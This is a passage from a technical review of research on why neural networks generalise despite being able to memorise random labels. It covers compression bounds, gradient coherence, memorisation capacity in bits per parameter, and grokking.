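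Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, trained a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10. To save computing time, they built ten models, one per class, and trained each on the 5,000 images of its class and 10,000 images from the other classes. The combined classifier had 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy on random labels, compared with 72.8% and 54.3% on true labels.

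They describe this as exactly reproducing the 2016 behaviour, which is a little too strong, since Inception also fitted the true labels perfectly. The sampling may partly explain the difference. The model for dogs saw only 10,000 of the 45,000 non-dog images, so it could mistake many of the rest for dogs. But the Gaussian kernel that Zhang and colleagues used did fit every true label, and its test accuracy was almost the same, at 54%. The main point still holds, since these methods can memorise random labels yet do far better than chance when the labels are true.

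Wilson and Izmailov explain the result with two properties of a model. One is its support, the range of datasets it can fit at all. The other is its inductive bias, meaning how it spreads probability over those datasets. The Rademacher complexity that failed in 2016 roughly corresponds to support alone. Inductive bias shows up in the marginal likelihood, the probability that a function drawn at random from the prior would produce the training labels:

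$$p(y \mid X) = \int p(y \mid f, X)\, p(f)\, df$$

Their Gaussian process could fit any labels, but its marginal likelihood fell as they corrupted more of the labels. A small residual network with a prior over its weights showed the same trend. Both curves are approximations, and the Gaussian process curve comes from a two-class version of CIFAR-10, whereas the accuracies above come from the ten-class task. The downward trend is still believable, because smooth functions rarely give similar images unrelated labels.

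Smith and Le had already used this quantity, under the name Bayesian evidence, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017). Their model was logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 784 weights and one constant. It learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and it also perfectly memorised random labels for the training images. The evidence was a good guide to test performance, since both were best at the same regularisation strength.

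### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". It proposes combining a model class flexible enough to fit anything with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it makes complicated solutions less likely without ruling them out.

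The main illustration is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the smallest penalty uses only the first two terms. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial fits them by using the heavily penalised terms. It therefore passes the 2016 test, although there is nothing mysterious about it, and Wilson argues that anyone who thinks deep networks require new theory should say the same about this polynomial.

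Wilson's formal argument uses the countable-hypothesis bound, a close relative of PAC-Bayes bounds. Give every model $h$ in a countable class a prior probability $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the true risk and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error on $n$ examples.

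Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for one fixed model, the chance of the true risk exceeding the training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ for each model $h$ and solving for $t$ gives that model's margin, which is the square root in the bound. The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any model exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$. Since this holds for all models at once, it also holds for whichever one training picks.

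In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou and colleagues point out that any compression scheme implies a prior over models, because it gives the shortest codes to the models it treats as most probable. A model with a code of $K$ bits gets prior probability $2^{-K}$, so $\ln(1/P(h)) = K \ln 2$. The code must be self-delimiting (no codeword is the beginning of another), which adds only a few bits.

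For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ and 95% confidence, a model that compresses to 5,000 bits has a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.19$$

| Model | Size in bits | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses to 5,000 bits | 5,000 | 0.19 |
| Fits all labels, half of them corrupted | at least 121,000 | at least 0.92 |
| Fits fully random labels | at least 166,000 | at least 1.07 |
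| Small Inception, uncompressed, 32 bits per weight | 52.8 million | 19 |

Storing the random labels takes 166,000 bits, and the resulting bound of 1.07 on the gap guarantees nothing. The bound does give a guarantee for the 5,000-bit model, however large its model class. It therefore meets the 2021 requirement that a measure of generalisation should differ between true and random labels.

The row for half-corrupted labels is a problem for Wilson's further claim that these frameworks account for models that fit a mix of signal and noise. A model that fits every label must store the wrong ones, so the bound can't guarantee an error below 92%, which is worse than the 90% from guessing. Yet the 2016 networks did learn from the remaining true labels. The bound grows with corruption, as it should, but at this level of noise it guarantees nothing useful about a model that fits every label.

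### The bound on real networks

Lotfi, Finzi, Wilson and colleagues (2022) computed such bounds for trained networks in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They kept the random starting weights and trained only a small number of coordinates, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the weights. They then rounded the coordinates to a few values and compressed them. Their smallest MNIST model took 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, so a 5,000-bit network is plausible for an easy task.

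For CIFAR-10, the best bound on test error was 58.2%, well below the 90% error of random guessing but far above the small Inception's 14%. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100% for both a convolutional network and an MLP, each with 500,000 weights. Training with few coordinates could not fit the shuffled labels, and training with enough coordinates to fit them produced a compressed model larger than the training data.

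Wilson's 2025 article also cites a much tighter bound for CIFAR-10, 16.6%. It relies on a prior that Lotfi and colleagues built by training a network on part of the training set, and they themselves argue that bounds of this kind do not explain generalisation. Testing the pretrained network on the remaining training images gives a guarantee about as good, so most of the learning happened while the prior was being built, which the bound doesn't cover. The 58.2% figure is therefore the relevant one for this dispute.

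The 2022 paper lists other limits too. Its bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalise better, and they cover the compressed model rather than the network that ordinary training would produce. Wilson writes that recent bounds can tighten as models grow and cites the 2022 paper as an example, which seems to conflict with the paper's own list of limitations. On compression, Wilson replies that compressed models often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models do not need this kind of compression.

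### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues replied to this line of argument in August 2026. They say the classical theorem about capacity concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. In the newer accounts, individual models count as simple because they have a small norm, a smooth shape or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties, and they argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

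They argue, in part, that the simplicity of a single model depends on how one describes it, since the same model can be short under one encoding and long under another. Counting parameters is no better, because the family of curves $\sin \alpha x$ has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension.

They say Wilson's bound is essentially structural risk minimisation, a classical method that trades fit against complexity, so it may just be a form of regularisation. That would make it a poor match for networks that give up no fit. They accept that compression bounds such as those of Lotfi and colleagues apply to individual models and are informative. But such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

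Wilson has a good answer to the claim that no theorem exists. If a code is fixed in advance, fewer than $2^{5{,}001}$ models have a description of at most 5,000 bits. This class is small in the classical sense, so the guarantee for the class applies to each model in it. The guarantee holds for every source of data, without assuming that the world is simple.

But the guarantee comes from fixing the prior in advance, and the proof doesn't use simplicity. If half the prior probability goes to one arbitrary network with 1.6 million random weights, the bound allows that network a gap of only 0.6 percentage points at $n = 50{,}000$. The network would be wrong about 90% of the time on both the training images and new ones, so the bound would hold but be useless. A prior helps only if it favours models that can fit the real labels.

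Wilson responds to the concern about dependence on the encoding by pointing out that a compiler can translate any programming language into any other, so changing the language adds at most the length of the compiler. Wilson calls this length, typically a few kilobytes at most, negligible next to terabytes of data. However, the bound divides by the number of examples, not by their size in bytes. On CIFAR-10, adding one kilobyte to the 5,000-bit model raises its margin from 0.19 to 0.30, and adding five raises it to 0.56. The choice of language therefore matters a great deal at that scale, though much less with billions of examples.

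So the bound explains only part of a trained model's success. If training produces a short model that fits the data, the gap must be small, but the bound doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for real labels or that training will find it. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in classical theory, which can guarantee a small gap but not that a class contains a good classifier. But the classical guarantee for a low-capacity class holds before training, while the compression bound depends on how short the trained model turns out to be.

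### Where the preference comes from

It remains unexplained why training finds simple solutions and why simple solutions suit the data. On the first question, the linear case suggests that the algorithm is responsible, since SGD from zero always finds the smallest-norm fit. Wilson thinks the algorithm matters much less for deep networks. Lotfi and colleagues obtained nearly the same CIFAR-10 bounds for a residual network trained with SGD (74.7%) and with full-batch gradient descent (75.3%). Wilson also cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

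These results suggest that the architecture itself favours some functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) supports this idea by drawing a network's weights at random ten million times and counting how often each labelling of ten MNIST images appears. It compares these frequencies with those from the matching Gaussian process, which gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the main quantity in the paper's PAC-Bayes bound. On this view, simple labellings are likely before training.

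Wilson argues that larger networks do better because flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, take up a larger share of their weight space. But Wilson calls the reason for the stronger preference in larger models an open question. Flatness also can't be the whole answer, because Zhang and colleagues showed that all exact fits of a linear model with a single output have the same curvature, so it can't separate the good fits from the bad.

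Lotfi and colleagues explain why simple solutions suit the data by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several versions of this idea. The world might be simple, people might collect and label data in ways that build in simple patterns, or a preference for simple solutions might suit only some domains. They find the first too sweeping to explain much. For the last, they cite Batterman and Woodward, who trace success on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images, and Teney and colleagues, who found that standard ReLU networks suit image classification but are less suited to tables of data.

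Wilson concedes that an optimiser could in principle still reach a bad solution, but says it would have to be "actively adversarial". In the linear example, though, ordinary SGD ends at a worse exact fit if its starting weights have a large component at right angles to the data, since no training step can remove that component.

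## How training on random labels differs from training on true ones

The 2016 experiment proved that a network can memorise its whole training set, but not that it does so when the labels are true. A network with good test accuracy must have learned some patterns, but it might still store many of its training images one by one. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared the same networks trained on real data and on noise. One result in Attri and Guth's *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points the opposite way.

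Arpit and colleagues define "memorisation" as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. To create the noise, they either gave the images random labels or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Most of their experiments used MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST and a small AlexNet-style convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

They also gave effective capacity a formal definition:

$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \{\, h \mid \text{there is a dataset } \mathcal{D} \text{ such that } h \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}) \,\}$$

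Here $\mathcal{A}$ is an architecture and a full training recipe, such as 100 epochs of SGD with a step size of 0.01. $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the set of classifiers that the recipe can produce from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The classifiers can differ because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run. The effective capacity contains every classifier that the recipe could produce from any dataset. Like the classical measures, it is the same for real data and noise, so Arpit and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to explain generalisation.

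### Single images

If a network learns patterns that images share, some images should be easier to learn than others, whereas memorising them one by one should be about equally hard for every image. Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new image order, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, it classified many images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run.

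When Gaussian noise replaced the images, no image was reliably easier than another. If every image had the same 10% chance of a correct answer in each run, for example, nearly all of them would be classified correctly between 4 and 16 times in 100 runs. The counts for the noise images closely followed a chance distribution of this kind.

When real images had random labels, they differed less in difficulty than with true labels, but more than chance would explain. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the network still used some patterns that the images share. For instance, an image would be easy if its random label happened to match the labels of several similar images. The first layer of their convolutional network also learned recognisable image features from random labels.

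Their next measure was how strongly each training image affects the loss later in training. After $t$ steps of SGD, the sensitivity to an earlier training image $x$ is

$$g_x^t = \lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_t / \partial x \rVert_1$$

The sensitivity to $x$ is large if a slight change to $x$ would have changed the weights enough to alter the average loss $\mathcal{L}_t$. Computing it means tracing the effect of $x$ through every later step, so the team used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, and 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits. Only some of the images had a high sensitivity with real digits, but nearly all of them did with noise. The two kinds of data still behaved differently when each of the 1,000 images had its own class. It is hard to know how far these results carry over to networks a thousand times larger.

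The few influential real images suggest that networks do memorise a part of their real data. Feldman's 2020 definition, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, set out alongside several others, makes this precise for a single example:

$$\text{mem}(x, y) = \Pr[f(x) = y] - \Pr[f'(x) = y]$$

The network $f$ is trained on the full dataset and $f'$ on the same dataset without the example $(x, y)$. An image with a random CIFAR-10 label scores about 0.9, because a network trained on it nearly always returns the label and a network trained without it does so 10% of the time. A typical photograph of a frog scores close to 0, because a network can learn to classify it from the other frogs. An odd photograph with a true label can score high, and Wei and colleagues report that memorising such rare examples improves accuracy on similar rare cases in new data. Some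 memorisation of real data is therefore useful, unlike memorisation of random labels, which can't improve accuracy on new data.

### Patterns first, noise later

Arpit and colleagues also tracked how complicated the network's function became during training. They call an image a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most a small amount $r$ can change the class the network predicts. The critical sample ratio is the share of images that are critical samples. A high ratio means that many images lie next to a boundary between two predicted classes, so the function must switch classes often. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change no person would notice.

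To find such a change, they moved the image step by step in the direction given by the gradient and added random noise at each step to keep the search from getting stuck. The search can miss a change that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

On CIFAR-10, the critical sample ratio for validation images (images kept out of training) was higher after training on noise than after training on real data. In both cases it rose over the epochs and then levelled off. When between 20% and 80% of the labels were replaced with random ones, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted much of the training set, then fell while the critical sample ratio rose steeply. The network had first learned patterns from the images with true labels, and the function it computed became much more complicated once it started to fit the wrong labels.

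Other researchers have since found this order many times. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, studied it in 89 training runs of an MLP on MNIST. They measured how much the network's predictions reveal about an image's corrupted label once its true class is known. This quantity rose on the training images as the network memorised the wrong labels, but stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, because nothing about an image predicts which wrong label it will get.

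In one experiment, they replaced every label with one of the nine wrong classes at random, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. These labels are still informative, because a 7 is never labelled "7" and the network learns to avoid that answer. Randomised labels carry no information about the images only if the true class is as likely to be chosen as any other.

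### Regularisers that slow memorisation

Zhang and colleagues found that regularisers barely prevent memorisation. Arpit and colleagues tested a much wider range of regularisation strengths on CIFAR-10, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. For each setting, they trained one network on true labels and another on random labels, and they compared training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on true labels.

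Some regularisers made networks fit noise less well without making them worse at learning real data. Dropout was the most effective, especially in combination with training on images altered slightly to change the network's answer. These results don't contradict the 2016 ones, which mostly came from standard settings. Arpit and colleagues claim only that regularisers slow memorisation, so a network with dropout might still fit random labels given enough epochs. But this selective effect is further evidence that fitting noise and learning real data are different processes.

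### Agreement between gradients

None of this explains why networks learn patterns first, and calling the patterns "simple" doesn't help unless one can say what makes a pattern simple for a network. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) propose a mechanism based on the way gradient descent averages the gradients of individual examples at each step. Gradients that point the same way add up, so the weights move quickly in directions that help many examples. A direction that helps only one example contributes little to the average, so the weights move slowly along it.

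Their illustration is a linear model with six weights, trained on four examples and tested on a fifth. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and a private feature that equals its label and is zero for all the other examples. A shared feature equals the label in every example in the "real" version of the data and is always zero in the "random" version.

On the real version, the average gradient is four times as large for the shared weight as for any private weight. Training from zero therefore ends with weights of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four private features, which fit the training labels exactly. The fifth example's private feature did not appear in training, but the shared feature still gives a prediction of 0.8 times the example's label. On the random version, each of the four private weights grows to 1, and the prediction for the fifth example is 0.

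Those private weights of 1 would also fit the real version exactly, but training reaches a different solution. The squares of its weights add up to 0.8, compared with 4 for the private weights, so this is another case of SGD from zero reaching the smallest-norm fit. Chatterjee and Zielinski prefer the explanation through gradients because it also applies to deep networks, where training does not always reach the smallest-norm fit.

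They measure the agreement among $m$ gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ as

$$\alpha = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i \right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

The product $m\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples helped by a step for one example, counting that example itself. It equals 1 if all the gradients are at right angles to one another and $m$ if they are identical. In the toy data it is 2.5 for the real version and 1 for the random one.

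For a realistic case, they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet and on a copy in which Gaussian noise replaced the images, and measured agreement ($m\alpha$) on samples of 50,000 examples. With real images, $m\alpha$ peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, but with noise it mostly stayed below 5.

The measure also explains why some images are easier to learn than others. Chatterjee and Zielinski collected 500,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and 500,000 that it learns late. The gradients of the easy images agreed much more. When the researchers trained a network on one image at a time, easy images took no fewer steps than hard ones, so an image is easy because of what it has in common with other images. A network trained only on hard images classified 17% of new easy images correctly, against 71% for one trained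 on easy images. This suggests that hard images do not lie along the boundaries between classes, because learning them should then have been enough to classify the easy ones.

AlexNet was an exception, because its $m\alpha$ also reached 40 on noise images, though this happened later in training than on real images and was less than half the peak reached there. Chatterjee and Zielinski examined each layer separately and found that the first layer's gradients for noise images were nearly at right angles to one another. They think the first layer memorised the images, which let the higher layers treat all the examples alike. That is plausible, but, as they acknowledge, it means that agreement across the whole network can't reliably detect memorisation.

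Their theorem is weak for a similar reason. It bounds the generalisation gap by a sum over training steps that contains the factor $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$. If $m\alpha$ is 40 in a sample of 50,000, then $\alpha$ is 0.0008 and the factor is 1.4136, compared with 1.4142 for gradients at right angles. The bound hardly distinguishes real data from noise, and they describe it as useful only in a qualitative sense.

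The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment in which Chatterjee and Zielinski changed it. They computed the gradient separately for three groups of 256 images and, for each weight, used the median of the three values instead of their average. This removes many gradient directions that come from only one group.

| ImageNet training images | Generalisation gap, average | Generalisation gap, median |
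|---|---|---|
| All real | 47 points | 43 points |
| Half replaced by noise | 77 points | 26 points |

With half the images replaced by noise, the median version of SGD learned the real images and almost none of the noise. When all the images were noise, it learned nothing, although ordinary SGD memorised them. A related method, which clips the most extreme gradient values in each batch, similarly reduced networks' ability to fit random labels on MNIST much more than their ability to fit true ones.

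Suppressing weak directions stops networks from memorising noise, but on clean ImageNet it closed only four points of the 47-point generalisation gap. At this strength, it therefore leaves most of that gap unexplained.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

A network that has memorised random labels still assigns labels to new images. It might, for example, give each new image the label of the most similar training image. If all networks measured similarity in the same way, networks trained on the same random labels would then assign the same labels to new images.

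Attri and Guth tested this by training 20 convolutional networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, varying only the starting weights. They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy (uncertainty) of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one network is certain that an image shows a frog and another is certain that it shows a ship, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is split evenly between the two and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both are certain that it shows a frog, the disagreement is 0.

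Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. With random labels, the networks' predictions for the training images first moved apart, then converged almost completely as they fitted the labels. On the test images, the networks' confidence and disagreement both kept growing. When Attri and Guth replaced the images with random pixels, the disagreement on new inputs closely matched that of 20 networks each picking a class independently at random.

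Networks trained on random labels for real images stayed somewhat below that level. They may have a little in common, which would fit the 2017 finding that random labels are not equally hard to learn for all images, though the comparison assumes that all 20 networks are equally confident. Either way, what a memorising network does with a new image depends mostly on its starting weights, which a fixed rule such as "copy the nearest training image" can't explain.

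### Width and training time

Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network must be to memorise more images. They trained networks of eight widths on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for at most 100 epochs. On logarithmic scales, the width needed to fit the data rose roughly in a straight line with the number of images. With a fixed batch size, the slope was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. At a slope of 0.4, 16 times as many images require a network about three times as wide, which has about nine times as many weights because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width. For random pixels, the network must be four to seven times as wide.

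The time to fit the data was more surprising. For networks four times as wide as their basic design, Attri and Guth recorded the first epoch $t_{95}$ at which training accuracy reached 95%. With $n$ training images, a simple rule fits the results:

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With a fixed batch size of 108, the constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three kinds of data, while $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. If $b$ is 75,000, the rule gives $34.7 + 75{,}000/3{,}125 = 58.7$ epochs for 3,125 random labels and $34.7 + 75{,}000/50{,}000 = 36.2$ epochs for 50,000.

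| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 epochs | 59 epochs | 53 epochs |
| 50,000 | 12 epochs | 36 epochs | 31 epochs |

A network needs to see each image fewer times when the training set is larger, whether the labels are true or random. This is expected with true labels, because each additional image of a frog helps the network learn the others, but random labels are unrelated to one another. Attri and Guth conclude that networks don't store arbitrary image-label pairs independently and that learning some pairs helps with learning others, by a mechanism they have not identified.

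The rule also has a simpler possible explanation. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the total number of image presentations, $an + b$. This could consist of a fixed start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 steps with a batch size of 108, plus about 35 presentations for each randomly labelled image. The network would then finish the start-up phase in fewer epochs on a larger dataset, even if learning one image didn't help it learn any other. This would also explain why $b$ is almost the same for all three kinds of data.

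Networks fitted random labels in fewer epochs on larger datasets even when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and the step size in proportion to the number of images, which kept the number of steps per epoch constant. This is compatible with a start-up phase if its length depends on how far the weights have to move, because the steps became larger as the dataset grew. With random pixels and the same scaling, the gain disappeared on the larger datasets, which the networks failed to fit within 100 epochs. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once and present the rule as a summary of their measurements, not as a law.

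### A conflict over larger datasets

Arpit and colleagues had found the reverse. In their experiments, the number of epochs needed to fit the training set increased with dataset size, and increased faster when the data contained more noise. *Deep Nets Don’t Learn via Memorization*, a poster on an earlier version of their work, also lists this among its main findings. The studies differ in design in several ways.

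| | Arpit and colleagues | Attri and Guth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | MLP with 4,096 units per layer | Convolutional network, four times basic width |
| Noise | Gaussian noise in place of some images | Random labels or random pixels throughout |
| Training | SGD, up to 1,000 epochs | SGD with momentum, up to 100 epochs |
| Time measured to | 100% training accuracy | 95% for the fitted rule |

The kind of noise is probably not the main reason. Random pixels are close to Gaussian noise, and Attri and Guth found that the number of epochs also fell with random pixels when the batch size was fixed.

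The accuracy threshold could matter more. The time to reach 100% depends on the last image the network fits, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain a very slow one. If the time to fit an image followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 epochs, the network would fit 95% of the images in about 30 epochs whatever the size of the dataset. But going from 3,125 images to 50,000 would delay the last image by about 28 epochs on average. This can't be the full explanation, because with random labels Attri and Guth's networks also reached 100% sooner as the dataset grew.

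Another candidate is crowding. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random inputs with random labels. The number of epochs to reach 99% training accuracy depended mainly on the share $f$ of the network's storage capacity that the labels took up:

$$T \approx 12.1 \, e^{11.1 f}$$

This gives about 15 epochs at 2% of capacity, 37 at 10% and 3,100 at 50%. Song and Ye suggest that a training step that improves the fit to one example disturbs others that depend on the same weights, so the network has to keep relearning examples it has already stored, and has to do so more often as it fills up. In a network of fixed size, more data then means more epochs, as in the 2017 result.

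When a network is far below capacity, the training time in Song and Ye's data looks more like a start-up period. At under 4% of capacity, raising the step size from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the time from about 120 epochs to 17. At 38%, there was no such regular pattern. The number of epochs needed might therefore fall with more data while a network is far below capacity, then rise as it nears capacity.

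The 2017 networks were probably too far from full for this to reconcile the two studies. At the rate Song and Ye measured, about 0.8 bits per weight, 50,000 random labels would take up about 1% of the 20 million weights in an MLP with two layers of 4,096 units, and about 2% of Attri and Guth's network if its convolutions preserve the size of the image. Song and Ye measured that rate on Transformers, so it may not apply to either network. Their results also depend heavily on the details of training. Larger batches greatly reduced the effect of crowding, and scoring accuracy after each epoch instead of during it made fitting appear two to fourteen times faster. The architecture and the use of momentum could still explain the difference between the studies, and training the 2017 MLP with Attri and Guth's settings would test them directly.

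The two studies do agree that noise becomes harder to fit, relative to real data, as the dataset grows. By Attri and Guth's rule, random labels take 1.7 times as many epochs as true labels with 3,125 images and 3.1 times as many with 50,000. Arpit and colleagues had used this trend to argue that networks must be using patterns in real data. Their argument requires only that the ratio rise, whether or not noise itself takes more epochs.

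## Measuring memory in bits per parameter

A network that fits 50,000 random labels can memorise at least that many, but it might be able to memorise far more. To find the limit, researchers enlarge the random dataset until the network stops fitting it. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it fitted every image, started again from new weights with a larger sample. The largest sample it could fit perfectly was its capacity. They also checked that the loss had stopped falling and that the weights had reached a true minimum, so that a failure could not be due to stopping too early.

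With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had weights, and the number they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per weight than multilayer perceptrons did. Random labels were also easier to fit when there were more classes, although each label then carries more information (6.6 bits with 100 classes, 1 bit with two). Image counts are therefore hard to compare across tasks, and bits are a better unit.

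Bits per parameter is an old measure. A perceptron with $N$ weights can fit about $2N$ arbitrary yes-or-no labels, as long as the inputs have no special alignments, so it stores 2 bits per weight. In the same month as the 2016 paper, another Google Brain team looked for a similar figure for recurrent networks, which process their input over several time steps. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained them on $b$ random inputs with random two-class labels. If the network gets a share $p$ of the labels right, the information it has stored is

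$$I = b\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr)$$

A network that learns 1,000 random binary labels with 90% accuracy has stored 531 bits, and one with 50% accuracy has stored nothing. An automatic tuner chose the number of labels $b$, the step size and other settings to make the number of stored bits $I$ as large as possible, often using more than 1,000 training runs for one network size. Every type of recurrent network tested stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5.

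### Random text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It can predict its training text well either because it has stored the text or because it has learned the language, and with ordinary text we can't tell which. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) ruled out the second explanation by training models on sequences of random tokens.

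If each token comes from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal probability, it takes 11 bits to write down, and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704. A model's predictions can shorten this. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes only 1 bit, because a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The memorised information in a dataset $D$ of such sequences is the total saving:

$$M(D) = \sum_{x \in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\bigr)$$

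Here $p(x)$ is the probability the trained model gives to the whole sequence $x$. No sequence helps to predict another, so any bits saved must come from information the model stored during training.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models from scratch for a million steps each, on datasets of increasing size. While the dataset was small, the model memorised nearly all of it, so $M(D)$ grew as fast as the dataset. Beyond a certain size, $M(D)$ levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 675 megabytes of random data.

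Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Doubling the space for each weight added only 9%, so gradient descent evidently makes little use of the extra bits.

In models trained on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separated the information stored about the particular training data, which they call unintended memorisation, from the information stored about text in general. As the training text grew, unintended memorisation rose until it filled the model's capacity and then fell, while the model began to generalise better. Test loss got worse and then improved, a pattern called double descent, and the change came at about the point where the data exceeded the capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left for separate examples has to store information that the examples share, which means learning patterns.

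The 2025 paper calls this change "grokking", though the word usually refers to generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the same change without using the word. The figure of 3.6 bits is unchanged.

### A capacity figure for studying grokking

Song and Ye study grokking in the usual sense, in which a network memorises the answers long before it learns to calculate them. They trained small Transformers to divide modulo a prime $p$, where numbers wrap around at $p$. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because $2 \times 5 = 10$, which wraps around to 3. They used half of all possible divisions for training and the rest for testing.

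One would expect grokking to start once a network is large enough to memorise the training set. To test this, Song and Ye measured how much their networks could memorise by adapting the method of Morris and colleagues. They trained networks of six sizes, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 random inputs with one random label each. They recorded the most bits each network stored on any dataset and fitted a straight line to these values against parameter count. The slope was 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if they forced the line through zero.

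For $p = 113$ there are 6,328 training examples, and their labels would take about 43,000 bits to store if they were random. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. But networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without delay, so having enough capacity to memorise the labels was not sufficient to produce grokking.

Song and Ye then compared two training times for each network size: the time to fit random labels with the same number of bits, and the time to generalise on real division. Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls more. They proposed that grokking starts at about the size where memorisation becomes faster than generalisation. Across ten primes, the predicted starting sizes had almost the same ranking as the observed ones (a rank correlation of 0.988), though they were typically 48% too high. The fitted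 formulas also implied that no network would consistently grok for primes above about 168. This was roughly right, although Song and Ye found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199.

These formulas use the capacity figure to calculate the share of capacity that the labels take up, and an error in the figure matters little there. If the true capacity were twice as high, every share would be half as large, and the fitted exponent would double to give the same predicted times. Song and Ye use 0.785 as a common scale for their own networks, and their result doesn't depend on it being the true maximum.

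Morris and colleagues explained generalisation by suggesting that a network may have to learn patterns once it has no capacity left to memorise. This does not explain Song and Ye's results, because their networks learned to divide while they still had capacity to memorise.

### Adapters

LoRA is a common way to adapt a language model without retraining all of it. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $BA$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A rank-1 adapter for a 192-by-768 matrix has 960 trainable parameters, compared with 147,456 in the matrix itself. People share adapters as small files, so an adapter's capacity limits how much private training data its file could reveal.

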